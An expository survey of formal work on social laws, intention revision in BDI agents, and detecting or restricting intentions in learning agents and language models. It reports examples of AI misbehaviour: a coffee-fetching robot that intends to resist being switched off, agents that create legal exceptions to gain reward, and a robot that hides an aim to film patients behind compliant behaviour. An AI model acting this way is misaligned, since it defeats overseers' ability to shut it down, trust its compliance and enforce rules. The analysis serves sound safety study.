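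Later researchers used other logics, including alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what groups of agents can bring about over time. Others used automated planning, which has many existing programs for finding sequences of actions. *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz) translates the question of whether a law works into a planning problem. STRIPS is a standard language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. If a planner finds a way for the agents to interfere with each other while obeying the law, the designer has a concrete case to fix.

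Karpas and colleagues' method still needed a person to propose the law. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) automates this step with a program that searches through possible laws, runs the check on each one, and uses information from failed checks to decide which to try next. *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2023) extends the check to problems with numerical quantities. In this setting, showing that a law works may require a planner to prove that a problem has no solution, which can be difficult.

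These methods assume that actions have predictable results and that agents either reach their goals or fail. Fernandez and colleagues instead consider agents that collect rewards in an uncertain environment. For each agent, they calculate E, the reward it can expect from its best plan if all the others follow a default behaviour, such as standing still. The system is α-robust if every agent still gets at least α × E when all of them follow these plans.

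A strict law may make agents more robust but reduce what they can gain. Suppose that under a low speed limit, a vehicle can expect 40 points on an empty road and loses none of them in traffic, so α = 1. Under a higher limit, it can expect 80 points on an empty road but may lose 30% of them in traffic. The higher limit still guarantees 0.7 × 80 = 56 points, which is better than 40 even though the system is less robust.

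Fernandez and colleagues find the largest possible α by solving a planning problem for each agent on its own and then a worst-case problem for each. So far, they have tested this on toy environments. Their guarantee is narrower than the golden mean formula's, which covers every lawful strategy the other agents might choose. An α-robust law protects an agent only if the others plan optimally as though they were alone. A vehicle that obeys the speed limit but drives badly could cause larger losses than α allows for.

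### From actions to intentions

A social law, like a locked ward door, affects a robot's intentions only if the robot does not intend what it believes to be impossible. But a robot can break a law more easily than it can open a locked door, so the law "keep right" stops a robot from intending to block the corridor only if the robot knows the law and believes that it will obey. A robot that expects to get away with waiting there does not believe that blocking the corridor is impossible.

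An unacceptable goal may still be achievable. On the circular track, no lawful plan guarantees a vehicle an hour at the same station, because another vehicle may arrive behind it and force it to move on. But if none arrives, it can stay for the hour, so it can sensibly intend to try even though the law does not guarantee that goal.

A social law can also allow an agent to adopt more goals. Under Rao and Georgeff's strong realism, a robot cannot have the goal of crossing the corridor while it thinks another robot might make this impossible. Once it is sure all robots keep right, it can adopt the goal.

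To keep a robot from even intending to block the corridor, a designer has to restrict its mental state directly, for instance with one of Doyle's laws of thought. This may be worthwhile because the law on actions depends on the designer's list of possible actions, which may be incomplete. A robot that still wants to block the corridor might find a lawful method not on the list, such as keeping right while moving extremely slowly.

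## How intentions are revised when beliefs, desires or norms change

Suppose a hospital robot has planned its deliveries under the rule "keep right", and the hospital then makes a corridor one-way. The robot still has the same intentions, but it may no longer be able to carry them all out.

Most restrictions on mental states concern combinations of attitudes, so changing one attitude can make the whole state inadmissible. The agent then has to make further changes, which Doyle called accommodation. It can often do this in several ways, so a theory of revision has to specify which are acceptable.

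Theorists first worked out rules for revising beliefs. The AGM postulates of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) require, for example, that an agent accept new information and, if that information is consistent, keep its beliefs consistent. Intentions received much less attention. When Grant, Kraus and colleagues wrote *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (2010), they knew of only three papers that dealt directly with revising intentions.

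### A model with values and costs

Grant and colleagues describe a mental state with five components:

- B, the agent's beliefs, which include everything that follows from them
- D, a finite set of desires
- I, a set of intentions, each of which pairs an action α with a result θ
- v, a function that gives every set of desires a value
- c, a function that gives a cost to every set of actions the agent can price.

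The agent takes its intentions from a fixed list R of action-result pairs, or "recipes". The belief r(α, θ) means that the agent can do α now and that doing so would bring about θ.

The benefit of a set of intentions, ben(I), is the value of the desires it would satisfy minus the cost of its actions. In the table, goals(I) is the set of intended results, ⊬ means "does not entail" and ⊥ is a contradiction.

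| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The beliefs are consistent | B ⊬ ⊥ |
| A2 | The agent believes it can carry out each intention | r(α, θ) ∈ B for every ⟨α, θ⟩ in I |
| A3 | The intended results are consistent with one another | goals(I) ⊬ ⊥ |
| A4 | The agent intends nothing it already believes to be true | B ⊬ θ for every θ in goals(I) |
| A5 | No alternative set of intentions is better | no I′ ⊂ R satisfies A2–A4 with ben(I′) > ben(I) |

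A state is weakly rational if it satisfies axioms A1 to A4, and rational if it also satisfies A5. An agent with consistent beliefs and no intentions is always weakly rational, but A5 rules out having no intentions when the agent could do something worthwhile.

A3 is weaker than Bratman's strong consistency because it does not compare intended results with beliefs. The model has no dates, so if the two were compared, the belief "I am not at the airport" would contradict the intended result "I am at the airport". A designer can express some other conflicts through costs. In Grant and colleagues' example, taking both a taxi and a bus to the airport has infinite cost.

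### From Paris to London

An agent in Paris wants to be in London, to stop being hungry and to have a good meal. Being in London is worth 1,000 points, being there and not hungry is worth 1,035, and satisfying all three desires is worth 1,100.

The flight costs 500. A taxi to the airport costs 50 and gets the agent there early enough for a good meal. The bus costs 20 but arrives too late for one. The taxi and the airport meal together cost 90. Take-out food and a meal at home each cost 20 and stop the hunger, but neither is a good meal.

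| Plan | Value | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, airport meal, flight | 1,100 | 590 | 510 |
| Bus, take-out food, flight | 1,035 | 540 | 495 |
| Bus, meal at home, flight | 1,035 | 540 | 495 |
| Bus, flight | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses the taxi. Then a friend in London promises to take the agent to a fine restaurant, so the agent now believes that going to London will bring a good meal. With this belief, the bus, take-out food and the flight together are worth 1,100 − 540 = 560, while the taxi plan is still worth 510, so the agent switches to the bus.

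If bad weather had instead stopped all flights, the agent would have given up all three of its intentions. Going to the airport just to eat would have a value of 70 points and a cost of 90, a net loss of 20. Eating at home or getting take-out would gain 15 points (35 − 20), so the agent would adopt one of those intentions.

### Least change among the best options

Grant and colleagues give postulates for adding and removing beliefs, desires and intentions, and for changing values and costs. When the agent adds a belief, for example, it revises its beliefs by an AGM method and keeps its desires, values and costs. It then has to find intentions that make the new state rational. To add a desire, it also needs a value for every set of desires that includes the new one.

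If several sets of intentions are equally good, the agent chooses one that changes its old intentions least. Let I be the old set and I′ the new one. For every other optimal set I″, one of these must hold:

- |I″ ∩ I| < |I′ ∩ I|
- |I″ ∩ I| = |I′ ∩ I| and |I′| ≤ |I″|.

When the agent revises its intentions, it keeps as many old ones as it can. If several possible sets keep equally many, it prefers the smallest. Grant and colleagues argue that this saves effort and makes the agent more predictable to others.

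The rule can leave more than one option. After the friend's call, the agent can get 560 points with take-out food or a meal at home. Both plans contain three intentions and keep only the flight from the old plan, so the agent may choose either.

In Grant and colleagues' model, the rule of least change only decides between equally good sets of intentions, so an agent will abandon its whole plan for another that is one point better. Bratman's planning theory gives existing intentions more protection. Grant and colleagues place their model between planning theory and decision theory, in which an agent optimises continually. But their agent must have an optimal set of intentions after every revision, which puts the model much closer to decision theory.

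### Orders that change what the agent believes or wants

Another person may tell the agent to adopt an intention that it would not have chosen. Grant and colleagues describe four basic ways to comply, and the person giving the order specifies which one to use:

- The agent switches to an equally good plan that contains the intention. Asked to eat at home if possible, it gives up the take-out food and still gets 560 points.
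- It changes its beliefs. Asked to buy a birthday present at the airport, it comes to believe that it can.
- It lowers the cost of the action to zero. Ordered to take a taxi, it treats the taxi as free and expects 580 points.
- It adds a desire. Ordered to call a customer, it gives the resulting meeting a value of 1,100, as much as all its other desires together.

In the last three cases, an order changes the attitudes that the agent should use to judge whether the order is sensible. An agent told to do something impossible may come to believe that it can. If the boss explains that a deal has cut the taxi fare to 10, the agent expects 570 points and has the cost right. If the boss only orders the taxi, the agent may later take taxis that nobody asked for, because it still treats them as free.

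The values of added desires also grow quickly. Under the formula, each new desire is worth as much as everything the agent wanted before, so a second order of this kind would create a desire worth 2,200 and a third would create one worth 4,400. Yet the first order would fail if the call cost 2,000, because the meeting would be worth only 1,100. Grant and colleagues regard the exact value as arbitrary, as long as it makes the ordered intention rational.

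### A ban on taxis

Grant and colleagues do not consider a ban on taxis, but by their figures it would rule out the original plan, worth 510 points, and leave the agent with plans worth at most 495. The agent would also have to replace two of its three intentions, because without the taxi it would arrive too late for the airport meal. Take-out food and a meal at home are tied, and requiring the least change does not break the tie.

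The result depends on how the designer represents the ban. In the paper's closest example, an agent that is told not to fly deletes its belief that it can fly to London, just as it would in bad weather. If it treated the taxi ban the same way, it would return to the taxi plan as soon as it saw a free taxi and believed again that it could take one.

The designer could instead add a fine to the cost of the taxi. A fine of more than 15 points makes the agent take the bus. At exactly 15, the taxi and bus plans tie, and the agent keeps the taxi plan because that preserves all its intentions.

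Like other soft restrictions, the fine lets the agent break the rule. If the buses go on strike and the fine is 100, the taxi plan is still worth 410 points, whereas an agent that had deleted its belief about taxis would stay in Paris for a meal worth 15.

### The work of finding the best intentions

The Paris agent has eight recipes, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of intentions. Grant and colleagues describe an algorithm that checks every set, but the number of sets doubles with each new recipe. They prove that deciding whether a better set exists is NP-complete when the agent's beliefs are in propositional logic. Confirming that a weakly rational state is fully rational is co-NP-complete. Finding one better set shows that the agent's intentions are not optimal, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that no better set exists.

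Predicting what an agent will intend after a change is also hard. Deciding whether a given intention belongs to every optimal set is co-NP-hard, both before and after the agent adds a belief. These results assume that revising the beliefs takes a single step, although it can also require a lot of computation.

Looking only at plans similar to the old one does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent has two desires, p and q, each worth 2 points, and can achieve each with an action that costs 1. It believes that q would bring about p, so it intends only q. One change in its beliefs can lead to any of the four possible sets of intentions:

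- If it learns that q is already true, it intends nothing.
- If it stops believing that q would bring about p, it intends both.
- If it learns that p is already true, it still intends only q.
- If it can no longer do the action for q, it intends only p.

### From procedures to a database of dated intentions

Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge took a more procedural approach in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007). Grant and colleagues describe the paper as giving procedures for updating mental states and a logic that characterises those states. A procedure is easier to program than a list of postulates, but it does not show which other procedures would be equally rational.

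*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) sets out postulates for revising beliefs and intentions and characterises every procedure that satisfies them. It follows Yoav Shoham's proposal to treat intention revision as a database problem, in which a planner decides what to do and a database keeps the agent's beliefs and intentions coherent. Each intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and a time, and the agent can intend only one action for each time.

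The database distinguishes strong beliefs, about what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent intends, from weak beliefs, which assume that the agent will carry out its intentions. If SB is the set of strong beliefs and Cn adds all logical consequences, the weak beliefs are

WB = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I}).

This distinction solves a problem that Drew McDermott described in 1982. Dudley sees Nell tied to a railway track and plans to rescue her. Since he expects to succeed, he concludes that she is not in danger and drops the plan, which puts her in danger again. If he has only a weak belief that she will be safe, he still has a reason to rescue her.

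### When dated intentions are coherent

Van Zee and colleagues call a database coherent if the agent considers it possible to carry out all its intended actions with their preconditions met. Formally, the condition is SB ⊬ ¬Cohere(I), where Cohere(I) means that the preconditions for the whole sequence could hold for some choice of actions to fill the gaps between the intended ones.

The agent does not have to believe the preconditions will hold. A household robot can plan to cook dinner for guests without knowing whether they will come, but it has to drop the plan if it learns they won't. Grant and colleagues' A2 is stricter because it requires the agent to believe it can carry out each intention.

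Checking the whole sequence also reveals conflicts between actions. Bobby, the household robot in van Zee and colleagues' examples, can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, so the two purchases together are incoherent even though each is coherent by itself.

When the agent receives a new intention i, it first revises its strong beliefs if it has also learned something new. It then replaces its old intentions I with a set I′ that satisfies five postulates:

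1. I′ is coherent with the strong beliefs.
2. If i is coherent by itself, I′ contains it.
3. If i is coherent with all the old intentions, the agent keeps them all and adds i.
4. I′ contains nothing except i and old intentions.
5. The agent cannot restore any dropped intentions without making I′ incoherent.

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, and the planner adds an intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. Bobby cannot cook and shop at the same time or pay for both purchases, so it keeps only the new intention. Adding an intention never changes Bobby's strong beliefs, so an order to buy something does not make Bobby believe it has more money.

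The second postulate gives priority to the newest intention, however trivial it is. Van Zee and colleagues open their paper with a robot that leaves to buy beer, turns back to clean the house and is then asked to clear snow off a car. Their database would not prevent this behaviour by itself, so the planner has to reject unimportant requests before they reach the database.

The fourth and fifth postulates can also leave an agent with pointless intentions. If the Paris agent used this database and learned that all flights were cancelled, it would drop the flight but keep the taxi ride and the airport meal, since it could still do both. The database can represent that one action makes another possible, but not that one action is done for the sake of another. Khan and Lespérance's theory stores subgoals with their parent goals for this reason. It also keeps lower-priority goals as inactive,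 whereas an intention dropped from the database returns only if the planner adds it again.

### What the representation theorem leaves to the designer

The postulates often allow several results. According to van Zee and colleagues' representation theorem, a procedure satisfies them exactly when it uses a suitable plausibility ranking for beliefs and a suitable selection function for intentions. If ψ stands for the old strong beliefs, φ for the new information and Mod(φ) for the models in which φ is true, then

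- Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ψ)
- I′ = γ(Mod(ψ′), i).

The agent adopts the most plausible account of the world that fits the new information, and γ then selects which intentions to keep. A designer can therefore build an acceptable procedure by choosing the plausibility ranking and γ. The theorem is less informative about intentions than about beliefs, because the conditions on γ restate the five postulates. The theorem covers only plans up to a fixed time, since a single formula generally cannot describe beliefs about an unlimited future.

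The revised intentions can also depend on whether the agent processes new information together or in stages. In one of the paper's examples, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it cannot eat after the dentist, and it also receives an intention to see a film instead of eating. If it processes both changes together, it keeps the dentist visit and replaces the meal with the film. If it processes the belief first, it may drop the dentist visit to keep the meal, then drop the meal for the film. It then misses the dentist even though the visit didn't conflict with the film.

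Van Zee and colleagues offer one procedure that accepts the new intention if possible, then goes through the old ones in order of time and keeps each one that still fits. This would keep the dentist appointment in both cases. But if Bobby intends to buy food first and equipment later, and learns that it can afford only one, the procedure keeps the intention to buy food even if the equipment matters more.

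### Revising plans without values

Grant and colleagues' method needs a value for every set of desires, and most agent programming languages cannot express such values. In *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012) instead compare sets of intentions by the environments in which they would succeed. One set dominates another if it succeeds in every environment in which the other does. The agent looks for non-empty sets that no other set beats in this way, then chooses one that keeps the most intentions. It gives up all its intentions only if none of them could succeed.

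In one example, an agent with $1,700 intends to buy a laptop and a printer. It has chosen a Sony laptop that may cost up to $1,700, and the printer costs between $300 and $500. Either purchase alone would succeed in every environment, but the agent cannot make both if the laptop leaves too little money for the printer. The agent therefore drops one of the two intentions, and the method does not determine which.

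An agent is very cautious if it puts success in as many environments as possible ahead of the number of intentions it keeps. Suppose a robot has one errand that succeeds in all of 1,000 possible environments and nine that each fail in just one. If it revises its intentions, it drops all nine. Shapiro and colleagues note that a designer who wants a bolder agent can put the number of intentions first.

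In some formal models, it is better for an agent to change a plan than to drop a goal. For example, an agent planning to buy a computer and a printer could switch to a Lenovo, which costs at most $1,000, and have enough money left for the printer. If the agent has to change how it pursues a goal, it should change its existing plan as little as possible.

### Accepting a norm

Neither Grant and colleagues nor van Zee and colleagues include norms as a separate component of their models. In one example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, but can afford both only by robbing a bank in between. The two intentions are coherent because a robbery would make both purchases possible, so Bobby's weak beliefs include the belief that it will rob the bank.

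Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving the robot Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank, which would make it reject the second purchase. But Bobby might revise this belief, so they recommend removing the action if Bobby must never do it. A belief about what Bobby will do is a poor substitute for a norm, because evidence that Bobby could rob a bank is no reason to permit the robbery.

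*Logic and Ethics*, a paper listed on PhilPapers, models how accepting a goal norm changes an agent's actions and its intentions, especially the "prior intentions" it forms before acting. It argues that logics of norms and agency usually take one of two approaches. External models represent agency through the possible outcomes of actions, while internal models consider only the agent's intentions. The paper combines both approaches in a dynamic model.

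For example, suppose a hospital robot that intends to stay at its charger until noon accepts a norm to deliver a parcel by noon. A model that combines intentions and outcomes can represent the robot giving up its plan to stay, forming the intention to deliver the parcel and then setting off. A model of outcomes alone, such as whether the parcel arrives, would omit this change of plan, and a model of intentions alone would omit whether the robot leaves the charger in time.

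## Restricting the intentions of agents that learn their behaviour

In the models described so far, a designer can list an agent's goals and intentions and rule some of them out. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such list. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. A hospital that trains a robot this way gets a large set of numbers that determine what the robot does in each situation. No single number represents the goal of crossing the closed ward, so the hospital cannot simply delete that goal.

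A designer can define intention in terms of how an agent chooses and then test the trained agent for forbidden intentions. The designer can instead build norms into the training without referring to intentions.

### Intention as a reason for choosing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action, when guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent.

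In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 points to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he doesn't care about the car. Lighting the fire is then worth 60 points. The table shows how many points Bob would get by not lighting the fire if one of its results were guaranteed anyway.

| Guaranteed without lighting the fire | Value of not lighting it | Does Bob intend this result? |
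|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| The insurance pays out | 100 | Yes |
| The garage burns down | 60 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No |

If the garage burned down by itself, Bob would get the payout without lighting the fire, so he intends the burning as a means. He would still have reason to light the fire if only the car were certain to be destroyed, so he does not intend its destruction. By the same test, the dental patient intends to sit in the chair but does not intend the pain.

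A ban on intending to destroy Alice's car would therefore not stop Bob from lighting the fire. A designer who wants to prevent foreseen damage has to restrict outcomes as well as intentions.

### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. It contains a decision D, a utility U that the agent tries to maximise, and chance variables such as the payout. Random background factors also affect the variables, and a setting assigns a value to every one of these factors. A policy is a rule for choosing D based on what the agent observes.

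Suppose an agent follows policy π. It intends the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y, with e among those for O, and an alternative policy π′ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed as under π].

Here E is the expected utility, and the variables in Y are fixed only in their chosen settings. The sets of variables and settings must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller sets satisfy the inequality. Without the minimality condition, Bob's payout and Alice's car would together pass the test, and the car would count as intended.

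An agent may act for several reasons. In another example from the paper, Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and the charity also signs her up for a newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 40 points to her and the donation costs 50, so that donating is worth 70. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, she would get only 40, but two would give her 80, which is more than donating is worth. Each benefit belongs to a minimal pair, so Alice intends each of them. The newsletter belongs to no minimal set, so she does not intend it. With these numbers, she does not count as intending all three benefits together, because any two are enough.

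The settings exclude lucky results. For example, a spy sends submarines false directions, intending them to enter a minefield. If the signal fails and a submarine happens to choose the minefield on its own, the spy did not intend the outcome in that setting.

The diagram should represent what the agent believes. For example, suppose Louis plans to kill his uncle and, on the way to his uncle's house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his own model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

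### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues give a second definition of intention, based on behaviour, because a trained network does not come with a readable diagram of its beliefs or a statement of its utility. An observer fixes a set of outcomes and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the set is minimal, the agent intended those outcomes.

The two definitions provably agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every possible change to its environment and switches policies only when doing so strictly increases its utility. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, if at all.

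The test has been applied to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. An agent trained on the standard game, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, ran to the end even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. It did not adapt when the coin was guaranteed, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did adapt, and so counts as intending to get the coin. An observer could not tell the two agents apart as long as the coin was at the end of the level.

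Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a 2023 language model that much more capable models have since replaced. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

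They then instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana. It kept hinting when the user said "apple", so it had not intended that answer. When they added to the instructions that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey". The test detected an intended means as well as an intended end.

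Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions at first, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. The new wording may also have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. An intervention on a language model is text, so it can change the model's beliefs or goals as well as fixing an outcome.

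These demonstrations used individual exchanges, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way. Testing every minimal set of outcomes is also infeasible, which matters most to a designer who wants to show that an agent has no forbidden intentions.

### Removing the reason for an intention

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome O only if the causal diagram contains a path from its decision D through O to its utility U. If nothing the agent values depends on O, the agent has no reason to bring O about. A designer could therefore prevent an agent from intending a forbidden outcome by choosing an objective that leaves no such path through it.

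This does not work for outcomes that the agent needs as a means to its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a robot has to fetch coffee, which it can do only if nobody switches it off first. It therefore intends to resist being switched off, and the designer cannot remove that path while still rewarding the robot for the coffee.

A further problem is that removing a path from the designer's diagram does not guarantee that the trained agent acts according to that diagram. The CoinRun agent's designers rewarded it for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

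### Norms as a filter, a penalty or a separate objective

A designer can also restrict what a learning agent does without identifying its intentions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) compares several ways of doing this and develops an architecture called π-NoCCHIO.

Many such agents use Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get if it does a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

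Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α controls how quickly the estimate changes, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

One way to add norms is to have a supervisor remove the illegal actions and let the agent choose among the rest. This is a hard restriction as long as a legal action remains. But a legal action can lead to a situation in which every option is illegal. For example, a robot might lawfully enter a one-way corridor that leads only into the closed ward. It would then have no basis for choosing the least serious violation, because it has learned nothing about violations.

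Another way is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time it violates a norm. Alcaraz rejects this because, if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Cancelling the reward after a violation does not work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

π-NoCCHIO instead treats compliance as a separate objective, following earlier work by Neufeld. The agent learns one estimate for reward, Q_R, and another for violations, Q_V, in which each violation counts as −1. It first keeps the actions with the highest Q_V, and then picks the one with the highest Q_R. Alcaraz illustrates this with a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h.

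| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to a nearby parking spot at 50 km/h, and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a million points. When every action leads to a violation, it can still choose the one that leads to the fewest.

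This strict order also makes the taxi give up any amount of reward to avoid even a tiny risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore offers a variant with a tolerance. Suppose one action is worth 10 points with no expected violations, and another 15 points with 0.2. A strict agent takes the first, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 takes the second.

### Deciding when a norm applies

During training, π-NoCCHIO has to determine whether the agent has violated a norm, and norms have exceptions. It represents each stakeholder, such as the taxi company or the police, with a program called an avatar. For each norm, the avatars' arguments form a graph in which some arguments attack others.

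In the example, the norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which creates an exception. The police avatar replies that there is a parking spot nearby, which defeats the exception. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the ban applies, and a taxi that stops on the road receives a violation signal of −1. The company can remove the avatars after training, because the agent's estimates already reflect their judgements.

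Alcaraz tested the architecture on a simulated 10 × 10 grid with two stakeholders and norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, the strict agent had learned to avoid violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 points. In a second version, the simulation randomly cancelled exceptions to the speeding ban, and the agent learned to obey the ban when an exception was cancelled. In a third, an agent with a tolerance of one violation took a shortcut across the pavement for a higher reward. The method worked on a small grid with written norms, but a real street has far more states, and the facts are less clear-cut.

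### Different aims behind the same behaviour

An agent that complies with a norm may still have an aim that its designer would reject. Suppose robot A aims to deliver a parcel and robot B aims to record images of patients in the closed ward. The long way round passes the ward's windows, so B can record the patients from there. The values in the table already allow for the battery each action uses.

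| Action | Breaks the ban on entering | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ward | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Stay in the ward | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Go round | No | 8 | 1 |
| Wait | No | 0 | 0 |

Without the ban, robot A crosses the ward and robot B stays inside it. If the designer filters out illegal actions, or makes compliance a separate objective with priority over reward, both robots go round. A penalty of 5 points would reveal the difference between them, because A would go round and B would accept the penalty and stay in the ward. With any penalty above 9 points, both would go round.

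Ward and colleagues' test can tell the robots apart without letting either into the hospital ward. If somebody else is certain to deliver the parcel, A waits to save its battery, while B still goes past the windows. But the test only works if the observer thinks to make the delivery certain. A hospital that only counts violations would rate the two robots equally safe.

### Creating an exception to a norm

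In one of the taxi experiments, waiting for the passenger no longer lowered the agent's score, and the agent could legally speed in the evening if it was running late. It therefore waited until evening to pick up the passenger, which let it drive fast and get the highest possible score without breaking any rules. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside.

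He defines norm avoidance by what the agent does and what alternatives it has. An agent is responsible for an exception if its action makes the exception more likely than another available action would. It should not normally benefit from an exception it is responsible for. Even when it is not responsible, it should comply with the original norm if it can still reach its goal that way.

Alcaraz compared three ways of adding these requirements to the agent's priorities:

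- The first avoids violations, then avoids benefiting from exceptions the agent created, and then maximises reward.
- The second also prefers routes to the goal that comply with the norm even when an exception applies.
- The third also lets the agent use an exception that arose while it was properly pursuing another goal.

Alcaraz tried the three methods on six small, fully predictable cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, while agents using the first, second and third methods did so in four, five and six cases respectively. When an obstacle blocked the road, for example, the agent using the first method drove on the pavement although a detour was available, while the agent using the second took the detour. Alcaraz judged correctness by his own criteria, so the scores measure how well each method fits his definition, not how it would perform in practice.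 The second and third methods also need someone to label the agent's goals.

In two of the cases, an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. One agent takes less just to get this permission, while the other does so to leave more for its neighbours. Ward and colleagues' test offers a way to tell them apart. If both could buy electricity from the grid regardless of how much they took from the pool, the first would take its full share, and the second would still leave some for its neighbours.

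Alcaraz writes that "artificial agents cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions". Under Ward and colleagues' definition, agents can have instrumental intentions, since the first agent intends the shortage as a means of getting permission. Alcaraz does suggest studying agents' intentions in future research.

### Written rules for language models

Developers of language models also state restrictions in ordinary prose. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first draft included broad objectives, such as helping users achieve their goals, and rules, such as complying with applicable laws.

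OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users'. The order is fixed, as in a BOID agent type, but it ranks sources of instructions rather than kinds of attitude. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override within limits set by OpenAI.

The Model Spec has a section headed "No other objectives". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this section commits the company to optimising responses for the benefit of users, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them.

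In an example from Ward and colleagues, a video recommender gets one point whenever the user watches something. It can show what the user prefers or something addictive, and both policies earn the maximum reward. In both cases it intends the user to watch, so banning that intention would also rule out the helpful policy. Changing the objective to reward benefit to the user would give the recommender a reason to prefer the helpful policy.

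Unlike a formal restriction on mental states, a written rule does not guarantee that an agent will comply. In Doyle's theory, an agent cannot be in a state that violates one of its laws of thought. A developer who writes "no other objectives" still has to train the model to comply and then check whether it does. The behavioural test could reveal some violations. For example, if a chatbot gave shorter answers once the user was certain to stay for an hour, this would suggest that it had been trying to keep the user there.

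Prose also leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI says the preamble should help resolve ambiguities in applying the Model Spec. A formal state space specifies in advance whether each state is admissible, but this requires the designer to list the attitudes an agent could have, and nobody has such a list for a large language model.

A rule to obey the law also requires a definition of intention, because legal responsibility often depends on what the agent intended. Ward and colleagues' definition corresponds to direct intent, which covers only outcomes the agent wants, either for themselves or as means. Indirect intent also includes side effects that are almost certain. If Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, he intended its destruction indirectly but not directly. A developer who wants a model to avoid intentionally damaging property therefore has to specify which kind of intent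 the rule covers.
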